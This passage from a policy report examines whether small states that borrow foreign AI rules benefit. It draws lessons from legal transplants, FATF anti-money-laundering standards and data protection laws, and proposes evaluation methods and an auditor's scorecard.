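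None of the four small states in the comparison (Costa Rica, Norway, Singapore and Uruguay) asks agencies about a system's risks, legal basis, outside evaluation or appeal process. An auditor could use their registers to count systems but would learn little about whether anyone controls them.

Apart from registers, there is little evidence on how governments apply borrowed AI policy, but older regimes have longer records. The three analogies below concern whole legal systems, money laundering and personal data, where technology changes more slowly than in AI.

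#### Analogy: transplanted legal systems

Most of the world's legal systems began as copies of European ones. *Economic Development, Legality, and the Transplant Effect* (Berkowitz, Pistor and Richard, 2001) examines whether the way countries copied foreign law made a lasting difference. Of the 49 countries it classifies, ten developed their formal law mainly at home and 39 received it from abroad, mostly in the nineteenth century. It calls a recipient "receptive" if the country adapted the foreign law, chose it after comparing alternatives, or had a population that already knew the law's basic principles. Eleven of the 39 recipients qualified.

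They then combined five survey ratings from 1980 to 1995, including corruption and the efficiency of courts, into one measure of how well the law worked, which they called legality. Controlling for legal family and OECD membership, unreceptive copying was associated with a legality score 0.7 standard deviations lower. If the ratings followed a bell curve, that would move a country from the middle of the ranking to about the bottom quarter. Receptive copiers did as well as countries that had written their own law. With different ratings from 1997 and 1998, the gap grew to 0.87 standard deviations. Copying French rather than English law mattered less than copying unreceptively.

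Berkowitz and colleagues use Colombia as their example of careless copying. It adopted Spain's 1829 commercial code almost blindly but dropped the rule requiring state approval of new companies, with no sign that lawmakers had considered the effect. It introduced the rule late in the century, when most other countries had already relaxed theirs. Berkowitz and colleagues estimate that receptive copying would have raised Colombia's 1994 income per person from $1,400 to about $3,785.

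A regression on 49 countries is too weak to support that estimate. The researchers themselves decided which countries were receptive, and the receptive group includes countries such as Australia, where British settlers brought English law along with much else that could explain later success. Only four of the 28 unreceptive countries belonged to the OECD by 1994, so the effects of careless copying and of OECD membership are hard to separate. The researchers' advice is more modest than their estimate. They recommend that a country borrow from one with a similar legal heritage, or spend heavily on information and training before adopting the law.

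The study's findings are encouraging for small states. Five of the ten countries that developed their own law (Austria, Denmark, Finland, Norway and Switzerland) have fewer than ten million people today, and the Scandinavian ones did so by drafting laws together.

#### Analogy: money-laundering rules

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body, sets standards against money laundering that nearly every country has adopted in some form. FATF's guide to its method explains that assessors check a country's laws separately from the results those laws produce. A country can have good laws and poor results. According to Regulation Tomorrow's *Report on the State of Effectiveness and Compliance with the FATF Standards* (2022), 76 percent of countries had satisfactory laws by 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but many still struggled to investigate serious cases. Vixio reports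 in *More Work To Be Done, FATF Compliance Report Says* that 52 percent of countries had the laws needed to find out who really owns a company, while 9 percent had effective results.

For the Commonwealth, Sharman and Percy Mistry studied how these rules worked in three small states, using questionnaires, interviews and workshops held in 2005 and 2006. According to the Commonwealth Secretariat's *Case Study Synthesis, Conclusions and Future Directions*, Mauritius had 27 full-time staff in its financial intelligence unit and received an average of 70 reports of suspicious transactions a year, fewer than three per employee. Vanuatu's unit had one person, as the International Monetary Fund had recommended in 2003. Three years later, different assessors judged that it needed at least two more.

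Mauritius and Vanuatu both had the unit the standard required, so both would have passed a checklist. Dividing the caseload by the number of staff quickly shows the problem in Mauritius, but Vanuatu's shortage became clear only when somebody looked at the work left undone.

#### Analogy: data protection laws

Cape Verde, a state of about half a million people, has a European-style data protection authority. In 2022 it authorised more than 1,300 transfers of personal data abroad, about five every working day, and issued no fines. The figures come from *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (January 2026), in which the Center for Data Innovation, part of the Washington think tank ITIF, argues against European-style data protection laws.

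The Center reads Cape Verde's record as proof of pointless paperwork. It may be right, but the authority may also have gone a year without issuing fines because it warned companies informally or had no time left for complaints. An auditor would have to read the files to tell. According to the figures, most of the authority's visible work went into a permit system, so any country copying such a law should ask whether it wants its few specialists to work on permits.

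### Has it reduced harm?

Nobody appears to have measured whether a borrowed AI policy reduced harm in a small state. Researchers who studied older regimes found costs much easier to count than benefits, and studies of borrowed AI policy could have the same problem.

Commonwealth Secretariat researchers put the direct cost of the money-laundering rules between 2002 and 2005 at about $40 million in Mauritius. They estimated $6.25 million for Vanuatu, including lost business. That is roughly one percent of a year's economic output, compared with a quarter of one percent in Mauritius, though the comparison is rough because the two totals include different costs. The number of offshore banks in Vanuatu fell from 36 in 2002 to seven in 2003, after it required each to keep an office in the country with at least one full-time employee and its customer records.

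As for benefits, regulators in all three countries believed the rules had improved their country's reputation, but could not point to any business this had brought in. Hardly any mentioned less money laundering or corruption at home. The Commonwealth Secretariat's *Considering the Consequences* concludes that the costs exceeded any identifiable benefits, and that the three countries had adopted the rules mainly because they feared being put on an international blacklist.

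That conclusion depends on whose harm counts. A bank with no staff in Vanuatu may have been useful mostly to people hiding money from other countries, and its closure could be the best evidence that the rule worked. The researchers asked regulators and financial firms, who bore the costs, and did not try to measure crime. Borrowed AI rules can also impose costs in one country and bring benefits in others. A small state that requires local firms to report security flaws in foreign models may pay for protection that other countries enjoy. That can be a good reason both to adopt the rule and to ask those countries for money.

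Studies of data protection laws have a similar gap. The Center argues that poorer countries should reject wholesale adoption of EU-style AI and data rules, which it calls "regulatory imperialism". Its evidence of economic damage varies in quality. It links falling output in South Africa and Indonesia to data restrictions, but those figures cover 2013 to 2018, and the GDPR only took effect in 2018. The academic work it cites is stronger, but much of it concerns European firms. One study found that their profits fell by an average of 8.1 percent.

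By contrast, another study cited in the same report found that digital trade rose by as much as 14 percent in countries whose data protection the EU recognized as "adequate." Uruguay, with about 3.5 million people, is one of only two countries with that recognition that the Center counts as part of the Global South. Kenya and South Africa copied much of the EU's law but had not received the recognition, so they bore the costs without the main trade benefit.

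None of these figures measures privacy, which the laws exist to protect. A government that evaluates its AI policy by compliance costs and investment alone will conclude that almost any rule has failed.

### What a fair comparison needs

A fair test requires measuring the harm before and after the policy starts, both in the country that adopted it and in a similar country that did not. The second country shows what would probably have happened anyway. For example, two neighbouring countries could each review a random sample of refused loan applications before and after one of them borrows the EU's duties on lenders.

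| | Wrong refusals before | Wrong refusals two years later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower | 12% | 7% | −5 points |
| Neighbour without the policy | 11% | 9% | −2 points |

The borrower's officials will want to credit the policy with all five points of improvement. Two of those points probably came from something both countries share, such as better software, which leaves three for the policy. If each review covered 200 refused loan applications, the margin of error on that result would be about eight points either way, so the three points could easily be due to chance. With 2,000 applications in each review, the margin falls to under three points, but a small state may not refuse that many loans in a year.

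Counts of rare events are also an unreliable measure of whether a borrowed policy worked. In a country that averages five serious incidents a year, chance alone will produce three or fewer in about one year out of four, so a 40 percent fall in one year is very weak evidence that the policy reduced risk.

The number of reported incidents can also rise while the harm falls, because a new complaints office usually brings in more complaints. It is safer to use a measure that does not depend on the policy, such as re-examining old loan files or asking a sample of people whether they have been victims.

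The EU's ban on nudification apps applies in Denmark but not yet in Norway, so researchers could compare the two countries by surveying pupils in both this winter, close to the start of the ban, and again in a year. If suppliers withdraw the apps everywhere, Norwegian pupils will benefit too, and the comparison will understate the ban's effect.

The countries that did not borrow may also differ in ways that affect results. If only governments with competent regulators adopt a law, they will get better results than their neighbours with or without it. Starting dates set by someone else, as in Norway, reduce this problem because they depend less on how well a country governs itself.

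### A scorecard for one year and three years

Auditors rarely have a neighbouring country to compare with, but they can still check a good deal. The scorecard below is for a single borrowed policy. Its targets are suggestions, and a government should adjust them before the policy starts, when nobody yet knows which ones it will miss.

| Check | Ask to see | After one year | After three years | Sign of misfire |
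|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of text | The log, with source, version and alternatives considered | Complete | Shows a decision on each change at the source | Clauses that name bodies the country does not have |
| Posts | Payroll records for every post the policy needs | All filled, with stand-ins named | Filled for at least 30 of the 36 months | Posts unfilled, or one person holding four of them |
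| Cases | The case log and five complete files | One complaint followed through to a decision | Some cases that staff opened on their own initiative | No cases opened |
| Coverage | A list of who uses the systems, with exemptions marked | The list exists | Most affected people deal with a covered user | Exemptions for most users |
| Reports | Ten reports picked at random | Someone read each one and replied | At least one led to a change in a system or rule | Reports nobody reads |
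| Harm | A repeatable measure | Starting point recorded | Compared with the starting point and, if possible, a neighbour | The only figures are meetings held and guides published |
| Cost | Staff days, and estimates from five firms | Recorded | Set beside the measure of harm | Nobody knows |

An empty case log may mean that the harm is rare, that people don't know where to complain, or that staff are turning them away. Before calling the policy a failure, the auditor can submit a test complaint and time the answer, then ask the ombudsman, the consumer office and a local journalist whether they have heard of any cases. If they know of six and the authority knows of none, the policy is not working.

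The auditor should measure coverage by counting people, because counting firms can give the wrong answer. If a small-business exemption releases 31 of 40 lenders, but the remaining nine make 85 percent of the loans, the exemption spares many small firms while leaving most borrowers covered. A law can also cover every private company and still miss many people if it exempts the government, which in a small state may be the largest user of the software.

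Reviewing a random sample of ten reports is the easiest check in the table and perhaps the most revealing. The auditor asks what happened to each report and who decided. Barbados and Vanuatu required firms to report transactions above thresholds as low as about $5,000 and $9,000, which the industry regarded as a paperwork exercise. If eight of the ten reports led nowhere because they described trivial events, the government should raise the threshold. If nobody opened them even though they described serious events, it needs more staff.

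Each row should keep its own grade. An average would give a country with a perfect text and no staff the same middling mark as one with a clumsy text that officials enforce every week, even though people refused a loan are much better off in the second country.

Someone outside the agency that runs the policy should evaluate it. In a small state, the audit office may have nobody who understands AI, and the country's AI experts may have worked with the officials under review for years. Two neighbouring countries could solve both problems by lending each other an expert for a week to do the evaluation.
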